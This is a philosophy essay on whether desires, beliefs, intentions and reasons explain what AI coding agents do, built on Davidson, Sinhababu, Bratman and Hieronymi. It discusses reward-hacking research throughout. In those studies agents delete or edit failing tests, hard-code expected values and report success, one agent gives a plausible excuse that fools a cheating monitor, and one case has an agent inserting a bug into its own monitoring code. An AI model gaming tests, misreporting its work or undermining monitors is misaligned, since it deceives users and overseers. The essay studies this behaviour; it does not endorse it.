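# Whether reasons can explain what AI agents do, alongside learned goals and beliefs

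## Explaining an action by a reason, and how an AI agent comes to act

To explain an action by a reason is to say what the agent thought counted in favour of it, as when a man opens the window because the room is stuffy. Philosophers have discussed such explanations since Plato and Aristotle, and much of the modern debate starts from Donald Davidson's 1963 proposal that the reason is a desire paired with a belief, and that the pair causes the action. The question of how reasons explain actions now also arises for AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, often using a language model that can run software. Engineers tend to explain what such an agent does by what it learned to pursue and how it represents its surroundings. It is debatable whether that explanation already gives the agent's reason or leaves it out.

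### The deleted test

Suppose a user tells a coding agent to make a program pass its tests. A test is a short piece of code that runs part of the program and compares the result with an expected value. One test keeps failing. The agent deletes it, the remaining tests pass, and the agent reports success.

At least three reasons would make sense of the agent deleting the test. The test may have been obsolete, checking a feature that the program no longer has. The score may depend only on whether tests pass, and a deleted test cannot fail. Or the user may have wanted a clean run quickly and not much minded how. The right response depends on which of these reasons, if any, explains the deletion. An agent that removed an obsolete test may have done its job. An agent that was after the score needs different training, and one that misjudged the user's wishes may need only a clearer instruction.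 Aditya and Gerson make the same point in *Why did my model do that* with a more serious case, in which a coding agent puts a bug into the code that monitors it. The agent may be scheming against its developers or it may be confused, and the remedies are very different.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, cite a developer whose AI assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when tests failed. To measure how often agents take such shortcuts, they altered the tests in two standard sets of programming tasks to contradict the written specification. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 when the specification called for 2. An agent that followed the specification would fail, so any pass meant it had cheated. The instructions forbade changing the tests and told the agent to stop if it found a flawed one. On tasks from large software projects, GPT-5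 still cheated 76% of the time when a single expected value was wrong, and 54% of the time when two tests contradicted each other. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected the test and returned the expected value.

The wording of the instructions had a large effect. In a simpler setting, where the model could see the tests but had no tools to change them, GPT-5 cheated in more than 85% of cases when told only to implement the specification and leave the tests alone. Adding a request to pass all the tests made little difference, but telling the model to stop and report any flawed test brought the rate down to 1%. That seems to favour the explanation that appeals to the user's wishes, since the model mostly complied once those wishes were plain. But an agent that was after a good score would behave the same way if the new wording changed what it expected the scorer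 to reward. This ambiguity does not depend on the exact rates, which come from 2025 models and will have changed since.

### What makes something an action

Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what remains when we subtract the fact that my arm goes up from the fact that I raise it. In their encyclopedia entry *Action*, Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum contrast the raised arm with the arm of a sleeper who is being tickled, which moves although the sleeper does nothing. Similarly, a disk fault that wiped the test file would be a mere happening, whatever its effect on the test results.

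An action can also be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In a standard example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, a person turns on a light and thereby alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view, turning on the light and alerting the burglar are one event, and the person intended only to turn on the light. The coding agent used one command to delete a test, clear a failure and perhaps hide a bug from the user. A reason that explains why it cleared the failure need not explain why it hid the bug, because it may not have hidden the bug on purpose.

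Four terms recur in explanations of this kind:

- A *desire* is any state that favours an outcome or a kind of action. The term covers values and felt duties as well as wants, and Davidson's own word was "pro-attitude".
- A *belief* is a state that represents how things are and guides action accordingly.
- An *intention* is a commitment to a course of action. Someone may want clean teeth for months, and believe that only a dentist can provide them, without ever setting out; going requires that she intend to go. In the phrase "the intention with which" she acted, the word means the outcome she acted to bring about.
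- *Deliberation* is a process that weighs considerations for and against options and ends in a choice. It need not be conscious or in words.

These definitions concern what a state or process does, so they don't require consciousness. They also don't establish that a language model has desires or beliefs. People use these terms so readily that, as Heider and Simmel showed in 1944, they describe even animated shapes as wanting and believing things. So although the three reasons for deleting the test come easily to mind, that is no evidence that the agent had any of them.

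### Three kinds of reason

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes several uses of the word "reason" by the questions they answer. A *normative reason* is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of an action. A *motivating reason* is the consideration the agent acted on, whether or not it was a good one. An *explanatory reason* is a fact that explains why the agent acted, whether or not the agent considered it.

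The three kinds of reason all differ in a case of Bernard Williams's, which an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* retells. Sam orders a gin and tonic but gets a glass of petrol and ice, which he mistakes for his drink. Suppose he drinks it. No normative reason favours drinking petrol. Sam's motivating reason is that this is a gin and tonic, since that is what favours drinking it in his eyes, although it is false. Yet most philosophers hold that a falsehood cannot explain anything. The explanation is instead the fact that Sam *believes* the glass holds gin and tonic, and he was not considering this fact about his own mind when he picked up the glass. Some philosophers, known as perspectivists, would say that his reasonable belief gives him a normative reason after all. By the definition above it does not, because a normative reason must in fact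 count in favour of the action.

A person can also have a reason and not act on it. Someone may see two reasons for hoovering early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and act only on the first. Similarly, the coding agent could have had information that the test was obsolete, that the user was in a hurry, and that only passing tests earned a score. We can list the considerations that would justify the deletion, or make it intelligible, without knowing which of them the agent acted on.

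Some explanatory reasons are things the agent never considered. In experiments going back to the 1970s, people choosing among identical items tended to take the one on the right, then cited some superior feature of it. Its position helps to explain the choice, but nobody treated it as a reason for choosing. The second of the three candidate reasons, "only passing tests are scored", can likewise apply to the agent in two ways. The agent may have represented the scoring and deleted the test for the sake of the score, in which case the scoring is a motivating reason. Or past scoring may have shaped the agent to remove failures without any thought of a score at the time, in which case the scoring is only an explanatory reason. Understanding how both are possible requires knowing how such an agent comes about.

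### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights) that turns text into predictions of what comes next. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes the stages in which such models are trained. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. To predict it well, the model needs some grasp of how people behave, because an angry customer writes a different message from a satisfied one. During *post-training*, developers teach the model to play a character, typically a helpful assistant. They cannot specify how that character should behave in every situation, and the model may fill the gaps with what it learned about people in pretraining.

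Developers also use *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the kind of behaviour that scored well more likely. For a programming task, the scoring procedure can run tests on the model's code.

The trained model still only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers surround it with a program that treats some of its output as commands to *tools*, runs them, and adds the results to the text that the model reads next. Zhong and colleagues built two set-ups for tasks from large software projects. In the fuller one, the model could run commands and edit files for up to 50 rounds. An agent like this can delete a test through a series of ordinary steps. The model reads the task, calls the tests and receives an error message. After some attempts at a fix,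 it outputs a command to delete the test file, and the program runs it.

Between these steps the model may write text to itself, called its *chain of thought*, before it answers or acts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, systems that generate and compare several answers in this text have become mainstream since January 2025, with substantial gains in mathematics, coding and science. A chain of thought can look like deliberation, but one transcript in *ImpossibleBench* gives grounds for caution about reading the agent's reason from it. Claude Opus 4.1 had to make a database tool use new names for its settings in place of outdated ones, but the altered test required the value stored under an old name. The agent wrote code to suit the test and justified this as backward compatibility, meaning that older programs would continue to work. A second model, used to detect cheating,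 accepted the justification. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the agent had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task.

The *activations* are the network's internal numerical states while it runs. The weights usually stay fixed after training, but the activations change with every piece of text the model reads or writes. If an agent represents that the user is in a hurry, or that the test is out of date, it does so in its activations.

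### What training rewards and what the agent pursues

The reward is a number used to change the model's weights during training. The *learned objective* is what the trained system actually pursues, and it can differ from the reward. Suppose a model is trained to write programs, and every test in training is correct. The model will get a full score whether it aims to write working programs, make the tests pass, or please whoever set the task, so the scores alone can't lead the training algorithm to favor one of these aims over another. Models with these different aims behave differently only when something unusual happens, such as a faulty test, and by then training may be over.

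The problem is worse when a model can exploit its tests, because training may then reward the exploit directly. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) compares this to "teaching to the test" in schools, because the model satisfies the letter of its training but misses the spirit. Researchers usually call this *reward hacking*, and they now apply the term to finished agents as well. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld's *EvilGenie* (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment that made cheating easy, and found explicit reward hacking by two commercial products, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 larger tasks that range up to operating system kernels, found agents that had stored the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing the software. Even when the rewarded behaviour is the same, models may learn different things from it, so knowing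 what an agent was rewarded for is not enough to know its objective. In experiments for EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, one family of models carried a trained habit of hacking over to other coding problems much more readily than another family did.

An objective does not produce an action by itself either. The agent also needs a *world model*, a representation of its environment and of what its actions would bring about. For the deletion, the world model would have to include the fact that a missing test produces no failure. Objective and world model resemble desire and belief, and a bad act could stem from either. *ManagerBench* (2025) offers a way to separate the two sources. Many models chose harmful options that served their assigned goal. When asked to rate the options' harm on a scale where 1 means the goal-serving option is much worse and 4 is neutral, people averaged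 2.14, and GPT-5 averaged 1.74 and 1.83 in two settings. The models evidently could recognise the harm, so the fault seems to lie in their priorities. However, a rating given on request does not quite prove that the model also recognised the harm when it chose.

### Reading and changing activations

Researchers can look for such representations by training a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a network's activations, such as whether the model is treating a test as obsolete. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To investigate whether the agent uses it, researchers can use *steering*, in which they push the activations along a chosen direction while the model runs and see whether its behaviour changes.

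Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did both, using a method of reading activations much like a probe. The researchers had the model write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back in and recorded the activation pattern for each emotion. These patterns tracked more than emotional words, since the "afraid" pattern grew stronger when only the dose increased in a user's report of taking a painkiller. On programming tasks with requirements the model could meet only by cheating, the "desperate" pattern rose with each failure and peaked as the model considered cheating. Steering towards "desperate" increased the cheating and steering towards "calm" reduced it, which is evidence that these patterns influence what the model does. In some runs steered towards "desperate", the model's text showed no sign of desperation and its reasoning read as composed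 and methodical.

The "desperate" pattern should be counted as an explanatory reason rather than as the agent's *reason*. It can help to explain why the agent took a shortcut without being a consideration in favour of the shortcut. Similarly, jealousy explains why Shakespeare's Othello kills Desdemona, but he acts on the supposed fact that she has been unfaithful. The experiment does not show whether the agent acted on any consideration at all.

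### The questions in dispute

One dispute is over whether a desire and a belief are enough to make up a reason. If they are, an AI agent's reason for deleting a test could consist only of an objective of having no failing tests and a world model in which deleting the test achieves it. Critics object that such a pair leaves out the consideration itself, such as the test being obsolete, or leaves out the agent who acts on it.

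Another question is whether reasons cause anything. A probe might detect "this test is obsolete" in the agent's activations even though other processes alone caused the deletion. The representation would then be *epiphenomenal*, meaning that it has causes but no effects.

The remaining question is whether deliberation adds anything an overseer could act on. If weighing the considerations settles whether the agent deletes the test, an overseer could watch the weighing, interrupt it, or add another consideration. If something else fixes the choice beforehand, the overseer will have to work on the agent's objective and world model instead.

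## The view that a desire and a belief are enough

When Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers were convinced that reasons could not be causes. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, they thought that even in "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude", Gilbert's decision was not being given as a cause of his kneeling. Davidson was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus. He called the desire and belief that together cause an action its *primary reason*, and argued that we can find one, at least in outline, whenever a reason explains what someone did.

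### The primary reason

In the paper, reprinted as the first essay in *Essays on Actions and Events*, Davidson (2001) says that the desire must be for actions with some property, and the belief must be that this action, under a certain description, has that property. For example, someone who pulls up weeds because she wants a beautiful lawn favours anything that will make the lawn beautiful, and believes that pulling up these weeds will do so. We seldom mention both the desire and the belief, because either one usually makes the other obvious. The desire need not reflect a judgement that the action is worth doing. Davidson imagines a man who has a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never thinks, even as he gives in, that it would be worth it.

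The desire is for a kind of action, and any action of that kind will satisfy it. Hunter (2015) points out in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge* that a person who wants to turn on the light can do it with her left hand, her right hand or her nose, and that she could have the desire even if she never turned on a light. Her belief connects the desire to one particular action.

Davidson includes the words "under a certain description" to handle cases like that of a person who turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. He counts this as a single action. If a reason explained an action under every description, wanting the light on would be her reason for alerting the burglar, which is absurd. Davidson avoids this result by tying the reason to the description in her belief.

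Ferrero's *Intention* gives a harder case, in which an electrician flips a switch to check that a circuit works. He knows the bulb will illuminate the room but doesn't care whether it does. Davidson's account does not settle whether he illuminates the room intentionally. A coding agent would be in a similar position if it deleted a test to get a clean run, expecting this to mislead the user but not aiming to mislead them.

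### From "and" to "because"

Suppose a man exercises, wants to lose weight, and thinks that exercise will help. It doesn't follow that he exercises *because* he wants to lose weight, since he may do it only for the company. He can have a reason for what he does without doing it for that reason. So for the "because" to be true, there must be something more than the desire and the belief, and Davidson asks what it is.

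One answer is that the reason justifies the action. Every primary reason does this in a weak sense, since it shows that something counted in favor of the action from the agent's point of view. But the man's wish to lose weight justifies exercising in that sense whether or not it is why he exercises.

Another answer, which Davidson traces to the later Wittgenstein, is that a reason explains an action by placing it in a wider pattern. A. I. Melden's example is a driver who raises his arm as he nears a turn. The driver knows that he ought to signal and how to do it, and in this context raising his arm counts as signalling. Davidson replies that all of this could be true of a driver who raised his arm for some other reason. The pattern includes a reason and an action, but we still need to know how they are connected.

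Causation would connect the reason to the action, and we already understand how an event's cause can explain it. If the desire to lose weight caused the man to exercise, we can see how he differs from someone who has the same desire but exercises for the company. Davidson concludes that the primary reason for an action is its cause.

Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, observes that the main argument for this last step is the lack of any real alternative. This makes it an inference to the best available explanation, which would be undone by a satisfactory non-causal account of "because", such as some later critics have tried to give. But it is very hard to deny that a person can have a reason and not act on it, so any rival account has to explain the difference between having a reason and acting on it.

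The same argument applies to the deleted test. Suppose the agent wants to remove obsolete code and believes the test is obsolete, and also wants a good score and believes deleting the test will bring one. Either pair would make sense of the deletion. On Davidson's view, if we say the agent acted for the sake of the score, we are saying that the second pair caused the deletion. This is a claim about what went on in the agent, and the agent's own account could be wrong. Davidson allows that people make such mistakes. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be wrong about which desire made her do it.

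### Whether a reason is distinct enough from the action to cause it

Melden argued that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, and that a reason is not logically distinct from the action it explains. Several philosophers of the time gave versions of this "logical connection" argument, and Davidson answers each one separately.

In one version, giving the reason for an action only redescribes the action, so there is just one event and nothing for it to cause. Davidson replies that we often redescribe events in terms of their causes. For example, calling an injury a burn redescribes it by what caused it, but the injury and its cause are still two things.

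Another version of the objection is that the descriptions of the reason and the action are logically linked, whereas we learn of causal connections from experience. Davidson questions this link, since "She wanted to turn on the light" does not entail that she flipped the switch, or even that she turned on the light. Even if the descriptions were linked, the reason could still cause the action. If A caused B, we can call A "the cause of B", and "the cause of B caused B" is then true by the meaning of the words, but A still caused B. The way we describe two events can make a causal statement trivial, but it doesn't affect whether one event caused the other.

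However, whether a cause explains an event can depend on how the cause is described. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, Jill wakes up when Jack comes in. "Jack's walking in the room" and "Jack's stomping in the room" may describe the same cause, but perhaps only the second explains why she woke.

Davidson also considers whether wanting to turn on the light just means being disposed to do whatever one thinks will turn it on. If so, explaining an action by a want would be like explaining why something dissolved by saying it was soluble, which tells us something, but not much. But he thinks desires differ from solubility, which we define by a single test, because they also show in feelings and in actions they do not rationalise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now widely agree that the logical connection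 argument failed.

A related objection is that causes imply laws and reasons do not. H. L. A. Hart and A. M. Honoré noted that when someone acts because of a threat, we don't suppose that she would act the same way again in the same circumstances. Davidson replies that a causal claim implies only that some law covers the two events under some description, which need not be the one used in the claim. For example, a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* may cause a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, but the law that covers them wouldn't mention newspaper pages. Similarly, the laws that cover reasons and actions may be neurological or chemical. Davidson later developed this idea into a position called anomalous monism.

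Davidson did not think anyone could predict an action from a single desire. What later looks like *the* reason was often one consideration among many when the agent acted. He said a serious predictive theory would have to measure the relative force of the agent's desires and beliefs, but he did not offer such a theory.

### Caused in the right way

Davidson himself raised the best-known difficulty for his account. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They would rationalise letting go, and they caused his hand to open, but he did not let go intentionally.

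Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. The climber does not act at all, but in other cases the agent does act and gets what he wanted by luck. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a nephew driving off to murder his uncle accidentally kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. A coding agent could be like the climber. Suppose it wants a failing test gone, and writes so much text to itself about deleting the test that it fills the disk. An automatic clean-up then removes the test file. The agent's desire and belief led to the loss of the file, but the agent did not delete it.

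Davidson warned in a footnote that his conditions did not fully define the relation between a reason and an action. As Speaks explains, the 1963 paper gives only necessary conditions for acting intentionally. Sufficient conditions would also require that the desire and belief caused the action *in the right way*, and Davidson came to despair of spelling out what that way is.

One response, suggested by Alvin Goldman, is that the difference between deviant and normal causation is an empirical matter for science to settle. Speaks asks whether this would leave Davidson's "because" as unexplained as that of his opponents. A more ambitious proposal is that in a simple movement, such as opening a hand, the desire and belief must go on guiding the movement. When we do one thing by doing another, such as killing someone by driving a car, the result must also come about according to plan. This excludes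 the climber's case, because nothing guided the hand, and the nephew's, because he had no plan to run anyone over.

This proposal seems to classify the examples correctly, but it is hard to say what guidance is. If guidance means that the agent controls the movement, the theory assumes what it was meant to explain. If it means only that the desire continues to influence the movement, the climber's desire might do that too, by keeping him nervous and so keeping his hand open. Hunter points out that the climber also does not know of letting go as something he is doing. Davidson wrote elsewhere that anyone who acts must know what he is doing under some description, but he never used this to rule out the climber.

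The climber example gives us no reason to think that an ordinary, intentional letting-go has no cause, so it doesn't support the view that reasons aren't causes. It does, however, limit the sense in which a desire and a belief are enough. An intentional action may need no further kind of mental state, but the desire and belief must still cause it in a suitable way, and there is no generally accepted account of which ways are suitable.

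### Why the pair must include a desire

Davidson relied mostly on examples to show that a desire is always present when someone acts for a reason. Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, offers a general argument. The theory, named after David Hume, holds that a person is always motivated by a desire together with a belief about how to satisfy it.

The argument depends on *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit a desire. If a coding agent believes that a test passes and then receives an error message, it should give up the belief. If it *wants* the test to pass, the error message gives it no reason to stop wanting this, and it may try to change the program. Smith argues that having a motivating reason involves having a goal, that having a goal is being in a state that the world is supposed to fit, and that such a state is a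 desire. On this view, no belief could supply the goal, but the agent needs a belief to connect the goal with something it can do.

This claim is only about motivating reasons. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, someone keeps standing on another person's foot, and his motivating reason is his desire to hurt that person together with his belief that standing on the foot hurts. Smith therefore uses "motivating reason" for the desire and belief, not for the consideration the person acted on.

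Philip Pettit replied in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987) that Smith's arguments do not settle the issue in the Humeans' favour. One problem is defining direction of fit precisely. Smith explained it by saying that a belief tends to disappear when the person perceives that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to persist and make the person change things. But someone may still believe that two lines are equal when one looks longer, and may stop wanting something when she sees that she can't have it. *Changing direction on direction of fit* (2012) argues for understanding the difference in normative terms instead. For instance, we could say that a belief is at fault if it fails to fit the world, while a desire is not at fault for being unsatisfied. That may well be true, but it leaves a gap in Smith's argument, because a goal explains what people do through its effects on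 them, not through a standard it ought to meet.

Another question is whether one state could have both directions of fit. Law writes in *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* that Humeans believe in a strict divide between beliefs and desires. Some of their opponents think that a belief that one ought to help can move a person by itself. If "desire" covers every state that favours an action, these opponents can agree that a desire is present and say that it is the same state as the belief. I think Smith's argument shows that acting for a reason involves being in some goal-directed state, but not that this state is always separate from the agent's beliefs.

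### The strength of a desire and the chance of satisfying it

Sinhababu (2013), in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, supplies the measure of force that Davidson's paper lacks. His subject is intention, and on his account an agent intends an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The agent desires the outcome.
2. The agent believes that a certain situation will arise, and that behaving in a certain way in that situation would make the outcome more likely.
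3. If the agent believed that the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would make it start behaving in that way, without any further practical reasoning.

An agent can meet the second condition without expecting to succeed. A basketball player who shoots from beyond half-court in the last second intends the ball to go in, although he knows such shots rarely do. The third condition excludes people who have a desire and a relevant belief but haven't yet connected the two.

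The desire and belief move the agent by producing *motivational force*, which Sinhababu defines as a product:

motivational force = strength of the desire × rise in the probability of satisfying it

Forces for and against an action compete, and the agent starts on whatever it is most motivated to do.

Invented numbers can illustrate the case of the deleted test. Suppose the agent's desire for a passing run has a strength of 10, and the run has a 0.2 chance of passing if the agent does nothing, because the failure is intermittent. Deleting the test would raise the chance to 1, so the force in favour of deleting is 10 × 0.8 = 8. Trying to fix the program would raise the chance to 0.7, so the force in favour of fixing is 10 × 0.5 = 5.

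The agent also has an aversion to misleading the user, with a strength of 8. At first it thinks that deleting the test would raise the chance of misleading the user by only 0.1, so the aversion produces a force of 0.8 against deleting. After more thought, it notes that the user will read "all tests pass" as meaning that the program works. It now estimates the increase at 0.5, so the force against deleting grows to 4. In this example, fixing the program would mislead nobody.

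| Option | Net force if deleting adds 0.1 to the chance of misleading the user | Net force if deleting adds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the test | 8 − 0.8 = 7.2 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Fix the program | 5 | 5 |

Even if desires and beliefs explain everything an agent does, deliberation can change what it does by changing what it believes about its options. In this example, the agent deletes the test before deliberating and fixes the program afterwards, although its desires have not changed. The switch comes when its estimate passes 0.375.

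However, this kind of deliberation can only use desires the agent already has. If the aversion to misleading the user had a strength of 2, the agent would still favor deletion by 6 to 5, even if it became certain that deletion would mislead the user. Sinhababu's dissertation, *A treatise of humean nature*, similarly argues that reasoning in general can change a desire only if it starts from another desire.

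Desires also affect what the agent thinks about. Sinhababu takes from Hume the idea that a desire directs attention to whatever might help or hinder its satisfaction. A person who is locked out starts to work out ways into the house from facts she already knew. An agent with no aversion to misleading the user might never consider how the user will read the report.

It is also difficult to infer desires and beliefs from a choice. An aversion of strength 8 with an estimate of 0.1 produces a force of 0.8, and so does an aversion of strength 1.6 with an estimate of 0.5. An agent that cares about honesty but underestimates the risk would therefore make the same choice here as one that sees the risk but cares little about honesty. We would need other evidence to tell them apart, such as how each behaves when somebody points out the risk.

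### Bratman on intentions and plans

In 1963 Davidson denied that the intention with which someone acts is a state of any kind. By 1978, as Ferrero explains, he held that intentions are distinct states and identified them with unqualified judgements in favour of an action. Most philosophers of action now also think that intentions do not reduce to desires and beliefs, largely because of Michael Bratman's work.

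Bratman stresses that intentions control conduct, resist reconsideration, and serve as starting points for further reasoning. Suppose someone wants to go to Tanner Library at noon more than he wants to do anything else then. He might still be seriously considering a concert. But if he *intends* to go to the library, he treats the matter as settled and starts to work out which bus to take.

Sinhababu replies that desires and beliefs can explain all three features. A desire combined with a suitable belief about means controls conduct, whereas Bratman's objection concerned a strong desire by itself. Such a desire also directs attention to means such as the bus, which is how intentions prompt further reasoning. Sinhababu divides resistance to reconsideration into two parts. First, we don't constantly reopen our intentions, but we don't constantly reopen our beliefs either, so this needs no special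 explanation. Second, having one intention usually keeps us from forming a conflicting one, which he explains by our beliefs about what we will do. Someone who believes he will be at the library at noon can't sensibly plan to be elsewhere, just as someone who believes he won't be Pope at noon can't intend to issue a papal bull then.

I find the replies about control and further reasoning convincing, but the reply about conflicting intentions is weaker. My belief that I will go to the library depends on my intending to go, and if I began to favour the concert, I would lose my grounds for that belief. So the belief can explain why I don't plan other things around noon, but it doesn't seem able to keep me from switching to the concert when I'm tempted.

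The difference would show up in an agent whose options were closely matched. If the coding agent's estimate of the added chance of misleading the user moved between 0.35 and 0.4, the net force for deleting would move between 5.2 and 4.8, and the agent would switch between deleting and fixing each time. An agent with Bratman's kind of intentions would settle on one and stay with it unless it learned something important. Sinhababu accepts that people sometimes switch like this. His example is Tanya, who changes her mind between vodka and tequila several times on her way to the bar. He also describes Susie, who intends to leave her boyfriend but changes her mind when she sees him, though she learns nothing new. On his view, seeing him vividly has strengthened her desire. These cases show that intentions can be unstable, but they don't explain why people so often keep to a plan when the alternative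 looks about as good.

### Setiya on choosing reasons

Kieran Setiya objects that we decide why to do something as well as what to do. He might write a book for personal satisfaction, for a fragment of immortality or out of professional ambition. He may think that immortality is a good reason to write it and yet not write it for that reason, and he says that this is up to him. If reasons are desires and beliefs, it is puzzling how it could be up to him, because we can't choose our desires and beliefs at will.

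Sinhababu answers that we can have desires about which of our desires we act on. For example, Setiya may want to write for satisfaction and not for immortality. If this second-order desire is strong enough, it can stop the wish for immortality from moving him, so that he writes only for satisfaction. This works only if the wish for satisfaction is strong enough to make him write by itself, and if he knows which desire is about to move him. People who act from prejudice often lack this knowledge, so a sincere wish not to be prejudiced may fail to stop them.

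Sinhababu also argues that choosing reasons is harder than Setiya suggests. In one example, Jane, who is poor, receives a proposal from a rich, kind, old king. She would like to marry him for his kindness alone, but she knows she would have turned him down if he had been a commoner, so she cannot make his kindness her only reason. This seems right to me, and it is a good argument against the idea that we can act on any reason we accept. Sinhababu is also right that we seldom choose our reasons when we cook or cross the street.

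Sinhababu's positive account is less secure. Motivational force favours or opposes a behaviour, and writing a book for satisfaction involves much the same behaviour as writing it for immortality. The second-order desire would have to oppose writing from one of these motives without opposing the writing itself, and he says little about how it could. Setiya could also object that choosing a reason is something a person does when she treats a consideration as her reason, whereas Sinhababu describes one desire holding back another.

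### How much the account claims

Sinhababu claims that a desire and a belief related in the way he describes are *sufficient* for an intention, and that human intentions are built this way. But he agrees with Bratman that people could make artificial intelligences whose intentions are built differently. So an AI agent with a desire and a belief that met his three conditions would have an intention, but an agent in which researchers found no such pair could still have intentions.

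He also offers no account of acting intentionally, and his third condition assumes that someone can solve the problem of deviant causal chains. The coding agent that filled the disk could have met all three conditions for intending to remove the test, and the clean-up would still have removed it by accident.

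## The view that desires and beliefs leave out the reason or the agent

Davidson's followers have tried to specify how a desire and a belief must cause an action, so as to exclude cases like the climber's. Other philosophers think that specifying this would not be enough, because the account would still leave out either the consideration the person acted on or the person who acted on it. They generally accept that people have desires and beliefs, but deny that citing them is the way to give someone's reason.

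### Reasons as considerations

Suppose someone runs out of a house because it is on fire. If we ask her what made running a good idea, she will mention the fire, not her belief that there was a fire, although she would not have run without that belief. Several philosophers take such answers at face value. They hold that the reason someone acts on is a consideration that she thinks favours the action, and that such considerations are not usually about her own mind.

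Alvarez (2013), in *Explaining Actions and Explaining Bodily Movements*, gives the example of a gardener who waters plants at dusk because water evaporates quickly in bright sunshine. She must be aware of this fact to act on it, but it doesn't follow that her awareness is her reason. Davidson himself wrote that a reason points to some feature of the action that the agent wanted or thought obligatory. Hieronymi (2011) notes in *Reasons for Action* that such features are not mental states either.

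A person's belief can occasionally be the consideration that counts in favour of acting. Hieronymi imagines a congregation that asks everyone who does not share its beliefs to leave, so a visitor's own beliefs count in favour of leaving. But she argues that this cannot be the usual case. If our beliefs were what counted in favour of acting, making them more accurate would not improve our information about what we have reason to do. It clearly does, since someone who learns that there is no fire learns that she had no reason to run.

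False beliefs are also the hardest test for this view. Suppose the smoke came from a neighbour's barbecue. Like Sam with his glass of petrol, the woman acted on something false, so we seem to have to explain her running by her belief. If her belief explains why she ran when she is wrong, it should also explain why she ran when she is right, and the real fire then seems to play no part in the explanation.

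Jonathan Dancy avoids this result by holding that a falsehood can explain an action. On his view, "the house was on fire" explains why the woman ran even though it was not on fire. Her belief is only an *enabling condition*, which the explanation requires but does not include. So her own reason explains what she did. However, Dancy has to reject the principle that only truths explain, and Hieronymi thinks that is too much to give up. That seems right. If a neighbour asks why the woman is standing in the street, "because her house was on fire" is a mistake, and we would correct it to "because she thought it was".

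Alvarez keeps the principle by treating the supposed fire as the woman's motivating reason, and the fact that she believed there was a fire as the explanatory reason. Alvarez denies that this makes the explanatory reason a mental state. The phrase "her believing that there was a fire" can perhaps name a state, but in an explanation it stands for a fact, and we can replace it with "the fact that she believed there was a fire". The fact that someone is rich or diabetic can also explain what she does, and a fact about what she believes is as much a fact as these financial and medical ones.

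The best reply on Davidson's behalf accepts most of this, but distinguishes what a person believes from the state of believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the causal theory is compatible with the view that reasons are what the causing states represent. The woman's reason would then be that the house is on fire, and her state of believing this would help to cause her running. She would still be in that state even if the house were not on fire, so it could still have this effect. Similarly, a coding agent's reason for deleting a test could be that the test is obsolete, while an internal state that represents the test as obsolete causes the deletion.

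Alvarez objects that this gives up the claim that reasons themselves are causes. Glock (2014), in another paper called *Reasons for Action*, makes a similar objection to an amended version of Davidson's theory, in which the onset of a belief causes the action and the content of the belief rationalises it. They are right, but Davidson can concede this. He argued that something has to connect the reason someone acted on with her action, and a state with that reason as its content can connect them.

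Alvarez also objects to using this reply to fit reasons into the scientific picture. The argument she rejects is that mental states are brain states (or consist in them), that brain states cause bodily movements, and that these movements are actions. She replies that "movement" can mean either my raising my arm or my arm's rising. When I raise my arm, I cause it to rise, but the brain states cause only the rising, which is the result of my action and not the action itself. The distinction is a good one, but Alvarez sets aside the view of some causal theorists that an action is the whole process in which mental states bring about a movement.

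The climber presents a more serious problem. His desire and belief caused his hand to open, but he did not treat their contents as reasons. Hieronymi concludes that the agent must treat a consideration as a reason, and that this must help explain the action. It isn't enough for the consideration to be the content of a state that happens to cause the behaviour.

On Hieronymi's own account, someone who acts for a reason takes certain considerations to settle whether to act, thereby intends to act, and carries out the intention. The woman took the supposed fire to settle whether to run. There was no fire, but the fact that she took it this way can explain her running without appeal to a falsehood. The climber, by contrast, never settled whether to let go.

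Hieronymi describes the account as minimal. It leaves open what taking a consideration to settle a question involves, how an intention leads to a movement, and whether the relation is causal. She compares it to explaining a victory by saying that the winner earned more points. This tells us little, but any better explanation has to show how the winner earned them. Her account is therefore less a rival to Davidson's than a condition that a complete version of his must meet. Someone who found the states and causal relations that make up settling a question and acting on the answer would have found the "right way" that Davidson despaired of spelling out.

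### Explanation without causes

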